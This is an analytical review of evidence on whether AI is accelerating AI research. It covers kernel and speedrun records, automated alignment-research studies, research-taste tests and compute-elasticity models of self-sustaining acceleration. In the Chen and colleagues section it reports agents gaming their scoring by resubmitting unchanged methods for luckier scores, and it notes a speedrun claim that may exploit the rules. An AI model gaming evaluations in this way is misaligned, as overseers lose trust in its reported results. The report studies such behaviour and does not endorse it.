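| Improvement | Reported gain | Possible effect on AI progress |
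|---|---|---|
| Gemini kernel | 1% less training time | About four days of progress, once |
| Google's job scheduling | 0.7% of computing power recovered | Algorithms improve about 0.3% faster, if research gets its share |
| TPU design | No overall figure | Unknown |
| Synthetic data | No figure | Unknown |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's draft model | Token generation over 15% more efficient | Algorithms improve up to about 6% faster, if research gets all the spare chips |
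| OpenAI's kernels | 20% lower serving costs | Algorithms improve up to about 9% faster, on the same condition |

None of these gains by itself comes close to doubling the pace of progress. The total could be much larger if AI systems find many more improvements that companies keep secret, and companies have good reason to hide their best training methods from competitors. But engineers were already making kernels and draft models more efficient before AI could help, so only the gains beyond what they would have made without AI count as a speedup.

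### Optimizing code for a fixed goal

Company announcements describe successes, so it is hard to tell from them how quickly AI systems are improving at this work. Anthropic measures improvement by giving each model it releases the same task, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and that by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

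The size of the gain depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so this result does not mean that Anthropic can train its own models 52 times faster. Suppose a training program spends 98% of its time waiting for data from a slow disk. Removing the wait would make it 50 times as fast, but a company would be very unlikely to leave such a fault in the software that trains its frontier models. The 1% gain for Gemini is a better guide to the improvement still possible after specialists have spent years working on the code.

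Since every model gets the same task, the rise from 3 to 52 is good evidence that Claude became much better at optimizing code. The comparison with people is less complete, because Anthropic gives the time a person needs to reach a fourfold speedup but not the speedup the same person could reach in a week.

### Agents on research problems

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Alignment Researchers*, a study in which Claude agents worked on the open research problem of how well a weaker AI model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Anthropic connects this problem to the question of how people will oversee AI systems that are smarter than they are.

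The study scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If those were 60% and 80% accuracy, a method that reached 70% would have closed half the gap. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours of work and used roughly $18,000 of computing power.

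The agents proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with each other. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents spent far more hours on it than the two researchers could have worked in a week. The result also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, possibly because the agents found methods that suited the particular models and data in the study. A company would need to test a method that has worked only on small models before counting it as an improvement to its next model.

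Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested agents on a wider range of problems. Their agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong). Five agents worked in parallel on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. For each method they proposed, the agents could train the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. They then saw the method's score on several benchmarks and tried again. The scoring system disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

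The agents reduced all ten failures. For each failure, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, so the gains are unlikely to have come only from learning to pass particular tests. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, though even these were far smaller than frontier models.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, pulling ahead after 6.4 hours on average. But the comparison favours the agents, because they could revise their methods after seeing the results and the researchers could not. The agents' best score was also the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores, so it is partly luck. Chen and colleagues therefore see the result as evidence that agents can supply many promising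 methods for people to refine, not as a direct contest between agents and people.

Chen and colleagues also gave some agents a researcher's idea to start from, and those agents did no better than agents that chose their own direction. Both groups began by reading published research, so the result doesn't show that human ideas are useless. In a small test on sycophancy, agents achieved 29.4% of the possible improvement with that reading step and 20.7% without it. The test had only one run per condition, so the difference could be due to chance.

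The agents also needed supervision. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. None of these attempts became a reported result. In a real research programme, checking for cheating takes computing power and perhaps human time. The agents' running cost of about $4 an hour also doesn't include the chips for their experiments.

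One part of the study comes close to a model helping to build a stronger successor. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 training examples and raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training.

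That is a strong result for so little data, but the early version had already received some alignment training. Sonnet 5 also worked to improve scores on the same kind of automated audit used for the final comparison, and the audit covered only the ten failures. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvement would last through further reinforcement learning. The experiment shows that an AI model can do a useful part of a stronger model's training, although the training improved the stronger model's safety rather than its capabilities.

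### Choosing the next step

In all of these projects, people set the goal and the agents could measure their progress. Much of research judgement is deciding what to do when no score is available. Anthropic tested this kind of judgement using sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing.

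Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher went in an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. It showed Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the human's next step or the model's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, beat the human's step 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time.

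These percentages do not mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic chose the moments because the human had made a poor choice, so many reasonable alternatives would have been better. In another 127 moments, when the human had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, which also suggests that the judge did not simply favour answers from AI.

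The value of the models' suggestions depends on how often researchers go wrong. If they went wrong at one in ten decisions, and both rates applied to Mythos Preview, its suggestion would be better than the researcher's step about 24% of the time overall. It would be better more than half the time only if researchers went wrong at over two-thirds of their decisions. The true rate could be somewhat higher if the model often suggested the same good step as the researcher, since an identical suggestion can't be better.

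A model with worse judgement overall can still be useful as a second opinion, because a researcher who recognizes a good suggestion can accept it and ignore the others. The rise from 51% to 64% shows that newer models offer better alternatives when a researcher is about to make a mistake, but researchers don't know in advance when that will be.

### Judging research proposals

Researchers also have to decide which projects are worth starting. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models agree with experienced safety researchers' judgments about this. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals, which the researchers scored from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points.

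The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the proposal that researchers preferred 60% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, and Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would score 77%. Because there were so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so even Fable 5's result is only weak evidence of skill. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of agents. Models that improve at other tasks therefore do not necessarily come closer to researchers' opinions of a proposal.

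But disagreeing with researchers is not always a sign of bad judgement. Baig and colleagues estimated that researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before the discussions. Agreement reached 77% only after the researchers had talked and Baig and colleagues had removed the less clear cases. The test also doesn't show which projects would have succeeded, since nobody carried them out. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

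Fable 5's errors also followed a pattern. It scored 69% on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions. If those 74 were among the 92, it must have chosen correctly in only about four of the other 18, where both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models give too much weight to how well such proposals answer the question. This tendency may be easier to fix than a general lack of judgement.

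*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) cites analyses of AI's "experimental research taste". According to these analyses, AI's ability to direct its own research has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds a baseline set by human experts.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the papers that researchers went on to publish. Six models received the scientific literature up to 2025 and proposed new projects in four research areas. The models chose the tasks and methods that researchers pursued in 2026, but rarely proposed the same concrete approaches. Because a good idea might not match any published paper, experts also reviewed proposals without knowing which came from AI. They rated the AI proposals below the human papers, especially on expected success, and gave the lowest ratings to AI ideas that appeared in no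 human paper.

In their own test, on political science, Hall and Myers found that the newest models designed better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly failed to choose better questions. Models seem to do best at deciding how to test a question that someone else has chosen. That would fit the results of Anthropic's experiments, though *IdeaTaste* suggests that models can also struggle to turn a promising direction into a workable plan.

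### Is judgement the decisive part?

Anthropic argues that AI can speed up progress a great deal even if people still choose the direction, because most AI progress is incremental. Ideas as important as the transformer, the network design behind current language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again.

Claude can already do much of that work. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the cause and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two to three days. The fix didn't require a new idea, but it let the researchers who owned those jobs get back to their experiments sooner.

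Anthropic estimates that setting the direction is a single-digit percentage of the work. If the share were 5% and AI did everything else instantly, people could direct 20 times as much work as before, even if AI never learned to set the direction itself. Anthropic thinks AI may learn this too, as models became good at other skills that once seemed out of reach, such as explaining jokes.

The objection is that a task can take little time and still determine the value of the rest of the work. If a team has enough computing power for only 20 experiments a month and one in ten succeeds, faster coding still leaves it with two successes. A researcher who chooses experiments better, so that one in five succeeds, doubles that. Anthropic's experience supports this objection, since its employees now produce far more new ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

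Agents can partly replace good judgement by trying many options, but only when each test takes little time and compute. In the study by Chen and colleagues, testing 150 methods for 30 minutes each took about 75 hours of training on one chip. If each test took a week on a large cluster, running 150 in sequence would take almost three years. Judgement therefore matters most for decisions that take a lot of time and compute to test, such as which changes to include in a final training run.

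Companies can reduce this problem by testing ideas on small models first, as they did before agents existed. Agents make such tests much faster, but people or agents still have to judge which results will hold at full scale. The supervision methods that closed 97% of the gap, for example, did not carry over cleanly. Chen and colleagues propose training AI models to predict an experiment's outcome before anyone runs it, which would let companies reserve their computing power for the most promising ideas. If such predictions became reliable, AI would be helping to judge which ideas to test as well as helping to test them.

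## Do public records of algorithmic progress show a speed-up?

If AI speeds up the search for better algorithms, public records that depend on them should improve faster than before. The most useful records are all set on the same hardware, because a faster time must then come from a better method, not a better chip. A long series of such records also includes everyone's improvements, made with or without AI. Developers' announcements are a worse guide to the overall pace because, as METR (2026) notes, it is hard to compare the size of each advance with human effort.

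In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR checked seven series of records for a change in slope around January 2026. None showed a clear acceleration. The record in one of the seven, a contest to train a small language model quickly, has since improved tenfold.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

That contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, is the series closest to the work of AI companies. Contestants train a model with 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the same size as the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. They train it on web text using eight Nvidia H100 chips, and the clock stops when the model's loss on unseen text falls to 3.28. Anyone who beats the record publishes the new training code, and later contestants build on it.

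The record training time in the NanoGPT speedrun fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to about 3 minutes by January 2025. It barely changed until July 2025, then fell 20% in three months, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. By March 2026, it was 1.43 minutes, 31 times faster than at the start.

In April, METR (2026) classified all 77 records set by then. Shallow and moderate changes, such as adopting a new software library or adjusting a setting, made training about 21 times faster, while deeper ideas contributed a factor of only about 1.5. METR also traced where the ideas came from. Techniques that contestants took directly from papers or libraries gave a factor of 6.7, techniques they adapted gave 3.0, and techniques they invented gave 1.6.

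Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. The rapid gains of 2024 therefore came mostly from catching up with published research, which makes them a poor baseline for judging whether AI has sped up progress.

Some of the contest's ideas have proved useful elsewhere. Its most important invention was Muon, a new optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training), which the Chinese developers of the much larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted. In January, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy trained a model better than the largest GPT-2 for about $73, compared with roughly $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019 (quoted in Willison, 2026). Many of his latest improvements came from the contest.

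### What AI agents added

METR found four records that credited an AI agent alongside a person. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists the times before and after each record, so we can see how much these four contributed.

| Agent | Main change | Time before (seconds) | Time after (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiverge | Better coordination between chips and changes to connections between layers | 159.4 | 157.5 |
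| Locus | Part of the loss calculation merged into one kernel | 106.9 | 105.9 |
| Aster | More efficient use of memory by kernels | 92.1 | 91.68 |
| Station | Larger minimum training steps and shorter texts early in training | 90.96 | 89.76 |

Together, the agents' records made training about 4% faster. From the first of them to the last, the contest had 41 records in all, which made training 78% faster. The agents therefore set about 10% of the records and contributed about 7% of the progress on a logarithmic scale.

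METR judged none of the four ideas to be deep, but found them similar to recent human contributions. Station noticed that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the settings, a bug that people had missed for months. Nobody outside the teams knows how many failed attempts preceded these records, how much computing power the agents used, or how closely people directed them.

By August, METR had counted five records attributed to AI, which still accounted for a small share of the total progress. The official history may be missing others. In June, Wang (2026) reported that the AI company Recursive had cut the time from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, but Brunborg's list has no record between 79.2 and 76.26 seconds.

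The company Prime Intellect tested agents on another track of the contest, where the model and data are fixed and contestants try to reach the target in fewer training steps by improving the optimizer. In May 2026, after about 10,000 runs, its agents needed 2,930 steps, compared with a human baseline of 2,990. Prime Intellect found that the agents were very good at tuning settings and combining known methods, but struggled to come up with new ideas and needed new human records to keep improving.

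By August, people had moved the record well beyond that baseline. That month, Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compared 18 models over 153 runs. The best, Claude Fable 5, closed 81.7% of the gap between the starting point and the human record. A year earlier, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) had tested whether agents could reproduce records people had already set in the contest.

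### The other six series

In the CIFAR-10 speedrun, contestants race to train a network on a single chip to classify small images with 94% accuracy. Hiverge's system set the newest acknowledged record, cutting the previous time of 2.59 seconds by about 23%. That gain is large but not exceptional in the contest's history. The organizers have not acknowledged a later claim of 1.828 seconds, made with Claude Fable, and METR notes concerns that it exploits the rules.

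The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 Elo points a year (Elo is the standard measure of playing strength) since 2013 on fixed hardware, with no sign of acceleration. Its developers have credited a language model with only one change, which made the program 0.6% faster. Gurobi, commercial software for problems such as scheduling, became 13.1% faster in its 2024 release and only 0.6% faster in 2025.

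The matrix-multiplication series tracks a theoretical limit on how quickly the work of multiplying two square matrices grows with their size. Researchers have lowered the exponent that expresses this limit by only 0.0024 since 2010, and humans proved every improvement. Progress also looked flat in a contest to compress a fixed Wikipedia file and in a public library of difficult optimization problems.

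Some of these series are better evidence than others. Gurobi had not yet published a 2026 release, so its figures could not show any effect of that year's AI models. Years often pass between improvements in matrix multiplication, so a few months without one is only weak evidence against a speed-up. Only the two speedrun contests measure how quickly a neural network can be trained, so METR's finding about AI research rests mainly on them.

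### Two large jumps after August

The NanoGPT record fell to 67.56 seconds over the summer. A single submission then cut it to 39.9 seconds with many changes, including less precise arithmetic and a large table of short token sequences. On October 28, Brunborg reported a time of 6.7 seconds.

Brunborg's method uses the computer's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle during training, to build a lookup table from 37 billion tokens of text. The table lists which tokens usually follow each short sequence. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. For example, when it reaches "If you prick us, do we not", the table can supply "bleed", so the model doesn't have to memorize the line. Most of the gain comes from more everyday phrases, such as those in birthday wishes and advertisements.

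Training time for a model like this fell about 2.55-fold a year between 2019 and 2026, including the years before the contest began. At that pace, a tenfold improvement would take about two and a half years. METR's finding that the series showed no clear acceleration is therefore out of date, but two records are not enough to establish a faster trend. The contest's best time also improved 15-fold in about eight months of 2024, before AI was credited in any record. It is unclear how much AI contributed to either of the new jumps.

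The new method may also help frontier models much less than it helps the speedrun model. They train on far more text and have far more parameters to store common phrases in, so a table of those phrases might add little.

### The surge in software vulnerabilities

METR found a very different pattern in reports of software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit. The table gives the number of reports in 2025 and in 2026 up to the date shown, and the 2026 rate as a multiple of the 2025 rate.

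| Software | 2025 | 2026 to date | Rate relative to 2025 | Reports marked as linked to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL (transfers data) | 9 | 36 (June 24) | 8.3 | 42% |
| OpenSSL (encrypts connections) | 6 | 39 (August 5) | 10.9 | 69%, including unconfirmed cases |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (August 4) | 2.8 | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (August 11) | 2.5 | 1.3% |

Many, but not all, of the additional flaws are minor. At cURL, flaws rated above "low" severity rose from 2 in all of 2025 to 14 in less than half of 2026. Only three of those 14 are marked as involving AI. For the other 11, either people used AI without reporting it, or they also searched harder by other means.

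The security company VulnCheck recorded 10% more flaws that attackers had exploited in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, while reported vulnerabilities rose 45%. Attackers can take months or years to exploit a flaw after it is discovered. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) says that in November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks using AI. The agency described these attacks as faster and cheaper but not new in kind, so they don't show that the discovery of flaws has sped up further.

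### Mathematics before and after the autumn

In August, METR thought that mathematical discovery had accelerated somewhat, but it had trouble measuring by how much. Monthly combinatorics submissions to arXiv, a site where researchers post papers, rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July. More papers need not mean more discoveries, though. In *Where is the acceleration of science?*, Brand (2026) found that mathematical papers contained no more theorems than before. AI models that checked 4,800 proofs found, if anything, more errors in those from 2025 than in earlier ones. But this evidence mostly predates the rise in combinatorics papers.

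METR also counted solutions to problems on well-known lists of open problems. AI had helped settle three of these problems in 2026, including the Jacobian conjecture, which is on mathematician Stephen Smale's 1998 list. METR considered this weak evidence because such problems are rarely solved.

The evidence became much stronger in the autumn, and METR's "somewhat" now looks too cautious. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as the company described in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is also on Smale's list. That month, Anthropic and OpenAI also released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a central conjecture about the limits of efficient computation, as Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my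 kitchen* (2026).

One of the autumn's results was a better algorithm. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two standard assumptions about how fast certain problems can be solved, using a proof produced by an Anthropic model. The exponent in the running time for finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero fell from 2 to 1.9992. For a list of a billion numbers, that would reduce the number of steps by less than 2%, even if the new algorithm had no extra overhead. A major theoretical discovery can therefore have almost no effect on the speed of real software.

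### Why didn't the other records speed up?

One reason is that extra effort raises a count faster than it improves a record. Vulnerability counts grow with every successful search, while a record improves only when someone beats the best existing method. Suppose the quality of ideas follows a bell curve. The best of 100 random ideas is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 is about 3.2. Ten times as many attempts produce ten times as many ideas above any given standard, but the best one improves by less than a third. Contestants can combine several good ideas, so records don't respond quite as slowly as this example suggests.

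Old software also contains many flaws that nobody has looked for carefully, whereas contestants had been removing inefficiencies from the speedrun code for two years. If the easy gains had run out, that would explain the slow progress of early 2025. But Brunborg then found an improvement larger than all the previous records since January 2025 combined, so large gains were still available.

Differences in spending probably matter too. In April 2026, Anthropic announced up to $100 million in model credits for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. METR also cites Anthropic's report that engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit by morning. Someone who can get results this easily has good reason to run many more searches.

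An 86-second training run in the speedrun also costs less than 60 cents at the price Karpathy paid for chips, so a shortage of computing power for experiments can't explain the slow progress there. The cost of running the agents may matter more. In Prime Intellect's August test, Fable 5 had closed only about 41% of the gap after one day and needed more than a week to reach 81.7%. But METR quotes the AI researcher Jerry Tworek, who thought people had already used a great many tokens on the speedrun with little result.

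The task might also be harder for models than finding bugs. Prime Intellect's May experiment supports this, since its agents struggled to find new ideas. The autumn's proofs make it unlikely that models lack deep ideas in general, but proofs have a fixed goal, and a computer can check them exactly. A contestant has to choose which of many possible changes to try, and may need several training runs to tell a small gain from noise.

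Secrecy could hide faster progress inside companies. Some companies also restrict their public models. Anthropic, for example, limited Fable 5's help with building frontier language models, which could have reduced outsiders' use of it for similar work. But Fable 5 still came first in Prime Intellect's test, so the limits can't have hurt its performance there much.

Unlabelled AI use is a weaker explanation. It could explain why few records are credited to AI, and METR thinks it may have contributed to the speedrun's renewed progress in late 2025. But the overall pace includes every improvement, whether or not anyone mentions AI, so missing labels cannot hide a speed-up.

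The data may be too poor to show whether progress has sped up. METR used AI agents to collect and analyse its figures and warns that mistakes probably remain. Some series have too few entries to show a change. The dates of solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős are unreliable because METR had to infer them from the years of the papers cited.

### What a flat record can rule out

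The speedrun does rule out a very large effect on this kind of public research before the autumn. Between March and the end of the summer, training became about 1.27 times faster. At the average pace from 2019 to 2026, it would have become about 1.5 times faster in five months. If AI had made progress ten times as fast, as with reports of OpenSSL flaws, training would have become about 50 times faster.

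A modest speedup would have been almost impossible to see. If AI had raised the pace by a factor of 1.2, the upper end of Amodei's February estimate for Anthropic, the record after five months would have been only about 7% lower than without AI. A single submission in 2026 cut the record by 8.1%, so the timing of one good idea could have hidden the effect or been mistaken for it. Progress might also have slowed without AI, in which case a steady pace would hide AI's contribution.

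These records are even less informative about companies, which have stronger models and far more computing power. Small contests can also miss the most valuable discoveries. Hans Gundlach reports in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* that the efficiency gains from new algorithms have tended to be larger when more computing power is used in training. A method that barely helps a 124-million-parameter model could therefore be very valuable in a frontier model, and a trick that wins the speedrun might not help a frontier model at all.

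METR proposes a more direct test, in which researchers start agents from an old speedrun record and compare their progress with what people achieved from the same point. This would measure the agents' contribution separately from everyone else's, although the models' training data may already include the later human solutions. Starting from the newest record would reduce that problem, but researchers would then have to wait for people to make progress before comparing the two.

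## How far does faster work speed up progress when computing power is limited?

Researchers usually can't tell by reasoning alone whether a change to a model will help, so they have to test it. A speedrun contestant can test an idea for less than a dollar, but one test at a frontier company can tie up a large cluster for days. AI that makes researchers faster doesn't give them more chips to run these tests on.

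Better work can partly make up for a shortage of chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025) explain in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that researchers can choose and design their experiments more carefully, and can use small experiments to improve large ones. Sceptics reply that researchers eventually have to test their ideas in experiments that take a lot of compute, however well they prepare.

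### A formula for labour and compute

Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt that applies the exponents in Redwood Research's formula to AI progress as a whole:

overall research speedup = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (increase in compute)^0.45

The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both labour and compute doubles the pace of progress. Doubling labour alone multiplies the pace by 1.46, and doubling compute alone multiplies it by 1.37.

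We hold compute fixed to isolate the effect of AI help. The uplift of 2.83 that Kwa inferred from Anthropic's code output then speeds up progress by a factor of 2.83^0.55, or about 1.77. Doubling the pace takes an uplift of 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5, and quadrupling it takes about 12.4.

Redwood's own calculation, which applied the exponents only to algorithms, would turn an uplift of 2.83 into a speedup of only about 1.5.

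In practice, companies keep adding chips. Kwa estimates that compute grows about threefold a year, which by this formula would make research about 1.6 times as fast each year even if AI's help stayed the same. If compute grew eightfold over two years while researcher uplift reached 3.52, progress would be about 5.1 times as fast. Only a factor of two would come from AI help, so a company's total speedup could be much larger than the part due to AI.

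### When labour can't replace chips

Greenblatt's formula sets the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute at 1. This means that enough extra labour can always make up for a lack of chips. A more general formula, which Whitfill and Wu use, lets the elasticity vary. With compute fixed and the same weights, it becomes

speedup = [0.55 × U^((σ − 1)/σ) + 0.45]^(σ/(σ − 1))

where U is the researcher uplift and σ is the elasticity. (This is a different elasticity from the one between code and other research work.) The table gives the overall research speedup for three levels of uplift, and the highest speedup that any uplift could produce.

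| Elasticity (σ) | Uplift of 1.5 | Uplift of 2.83 | Uplift of 10 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.18 | 1.28 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 0.5 | 1.22 | 1.55 | 1.98 | 2.22 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.77 | 3.55 | None |
| 2.58 | 1.27 | 1.92 | 5.07 | None |

With an elasticity of 0.5, researchers would need to work 11 times as fast to double the pace of progress, and without more chips they could never make it more than 2.22 times as fast. With an elasticity of 0.25, they could not double it at all without more chips.

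The elasticity matters much less when uplift is small. If uplift is about 1.55, as Redwood guesses, almost any plausible elasticity gives a speedup of 1.2 to 1.3. If AI makes researchers ten times as productive, the speedup could be anywhere from barely noticeable to fivefold, depending on the elasticity.

### Estimating the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024, as computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the relative price of computing power halves and a company responds by using four times as much of it per employee, the elasticity is 2. If the company uses only 1.4 times as much, the elasticity is about 0.5, which means it can't easily replace one input with the other.

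Their first estimate was 2.58, which would make labour a very good substitute for compute. But it treats a given amount of compute as equally useful whatever the size of the company's best model. If a company's research compute and the compute needed to train its newest model both grow tenfold, the company can run far more small experiments, but no more experiments at the size of its best model.

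Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, using the number of frontier-sized experiments a company could afford as the input. Models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though chips became cheaper. Companies still devoted a growing share of their spending to experiments, which suggests that they could not replace experiments with labour. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

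The right estimate depends partly on how much researchers can learn from small models. If results from models a thousandth of the size always held at full scale, a company could run a thousand times as many useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu note that a fixed advantage of this kind would not change the elasticity, but AI could make a difference by making researchers steadily better at using small models to predict results at full scale.

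Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the question. The data contain only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. As a result, the number of frontier experiments never changes in their data, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate fell to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently.

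The median answers to OpenAI's November survey imply that losing 40% of a team's headcount is as bad as losing 30% of its compute. If so, the exponents in Greenblatt's formula should be about 0.41 for labour and 0.59 for compute, and doubling the pace of progress would take an uplift of about 5.4. If the answers partly reflect reluctance to lose colleagues, this estimate of the labour exponent is too high.

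A company could measure the elasticity directly. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) suggest randomly giving research teams different amounts of labour and compute. That would be expensive, so they also propose varying AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

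### From one speedup to continuing acceleration

If AI help makes progress 1.77 times as fast and then stays at that level, progress does not speed up further. Cunningham and colleagues use "self-sustaining acceleration" to mean AI progress that keeps getting faster without any growth in human labour or computing power. An intelligence explosion is an extreme form of this, in which capabilities grow without limit in a finite time.

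Whether this happens depends on the returns to research effort, usually written as r, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithms are more efficient when they need less compute to train a model to a given level of capability. If research effort and efficiency both triple every year, r is 1. If effort triples but algorithms become only 1.7 times as efficient, r is about 0.5.

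Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask whether these returns, r, are above or below 1. In the simplest case, AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, but the next improvement is also harder to find. If r is above 1, the extra researchers more than make up for the extra difficulty.

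If the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months, the second takes about 10.7 months when r is 1.2, 8.6 months when r is 1.9, and 16 months when r is 0.7. These figures assume that twice as many AI researchers make discoveries twice as fast. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r in three subfields of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9, though the data are limited.

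A shortage of compute for experiments makes the condition harder to meet. The table combines Greenblatt's exponent for labour with the conditions that Whitfill and Wu derive.

| Elasticity between labour and compute | Condition for an explosion with fixed chips |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r above about 1.8 (1/0.55) |
| Below 1 | Each improvement makes the next one easier to find |

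If Ho and Whitfill's range describes the return to labour and compute together, most of it would be too low for an explosion at an elasticity of 1. Whitfill and Wu find the condition in the last row implausible, because it would mean that human researchers alone could produce an explosion.

### Is the feedback strong enough now?

AI doesn't yet do all the research, so Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for self-sustaining acceleration that also applies to partial automation. The product of three quantities must be above 1: the return to research effort, the extra research effort that comes from more capable models, and the extra capability that comes from more efficient algorithms.

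They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had each been growing about threefold a year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The loop therefore sustains itself only if a gain of 4.5 points at least doubles research effort, or about 15% more effort per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

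The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any gain from AI. If Anthropic staff had since become four times as productive, as they reported in March 2026, the gain would average 9% per point. To meet the condition, their productivity would have had to rise about twelvefold over those 16 points.

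Even 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and it measures only people's output, which is one part of research effort. Applying Greenblatt's exponent reduces 9% to about 5%. Starting from Redwood's guess of 1.55 instead of fourfold would give about 1.5%. The survey also concerned Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8, so the points and the productivity gain don't match exactly.

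But this average covers more than a year, and newer models may add much more per point than older ones. The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate, that algorithms across the whole development process become ten times as efficient each year. That would raise the return to research to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, just below the 9% figure. OpenAI, however, reported in July that the share of its research compute going to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year without an equal rise in algorithmic progress, the return is lower and the threshold is higher.

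In a 2026 note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. The calculation is more useful for identifying what companies should measure than for deciding whether the threshold has been crossed.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates two kinds of improvement. More capable models can take on more kinds of research task, while more efficient models can use the same chips to do more of the tasks they already handle. Self-sustaining acceleration needs both, because without gains in capability the tasks that still needed people would delay the rest, and without gains in efficiency the fixed supply of chips would limit how much work the models could do.

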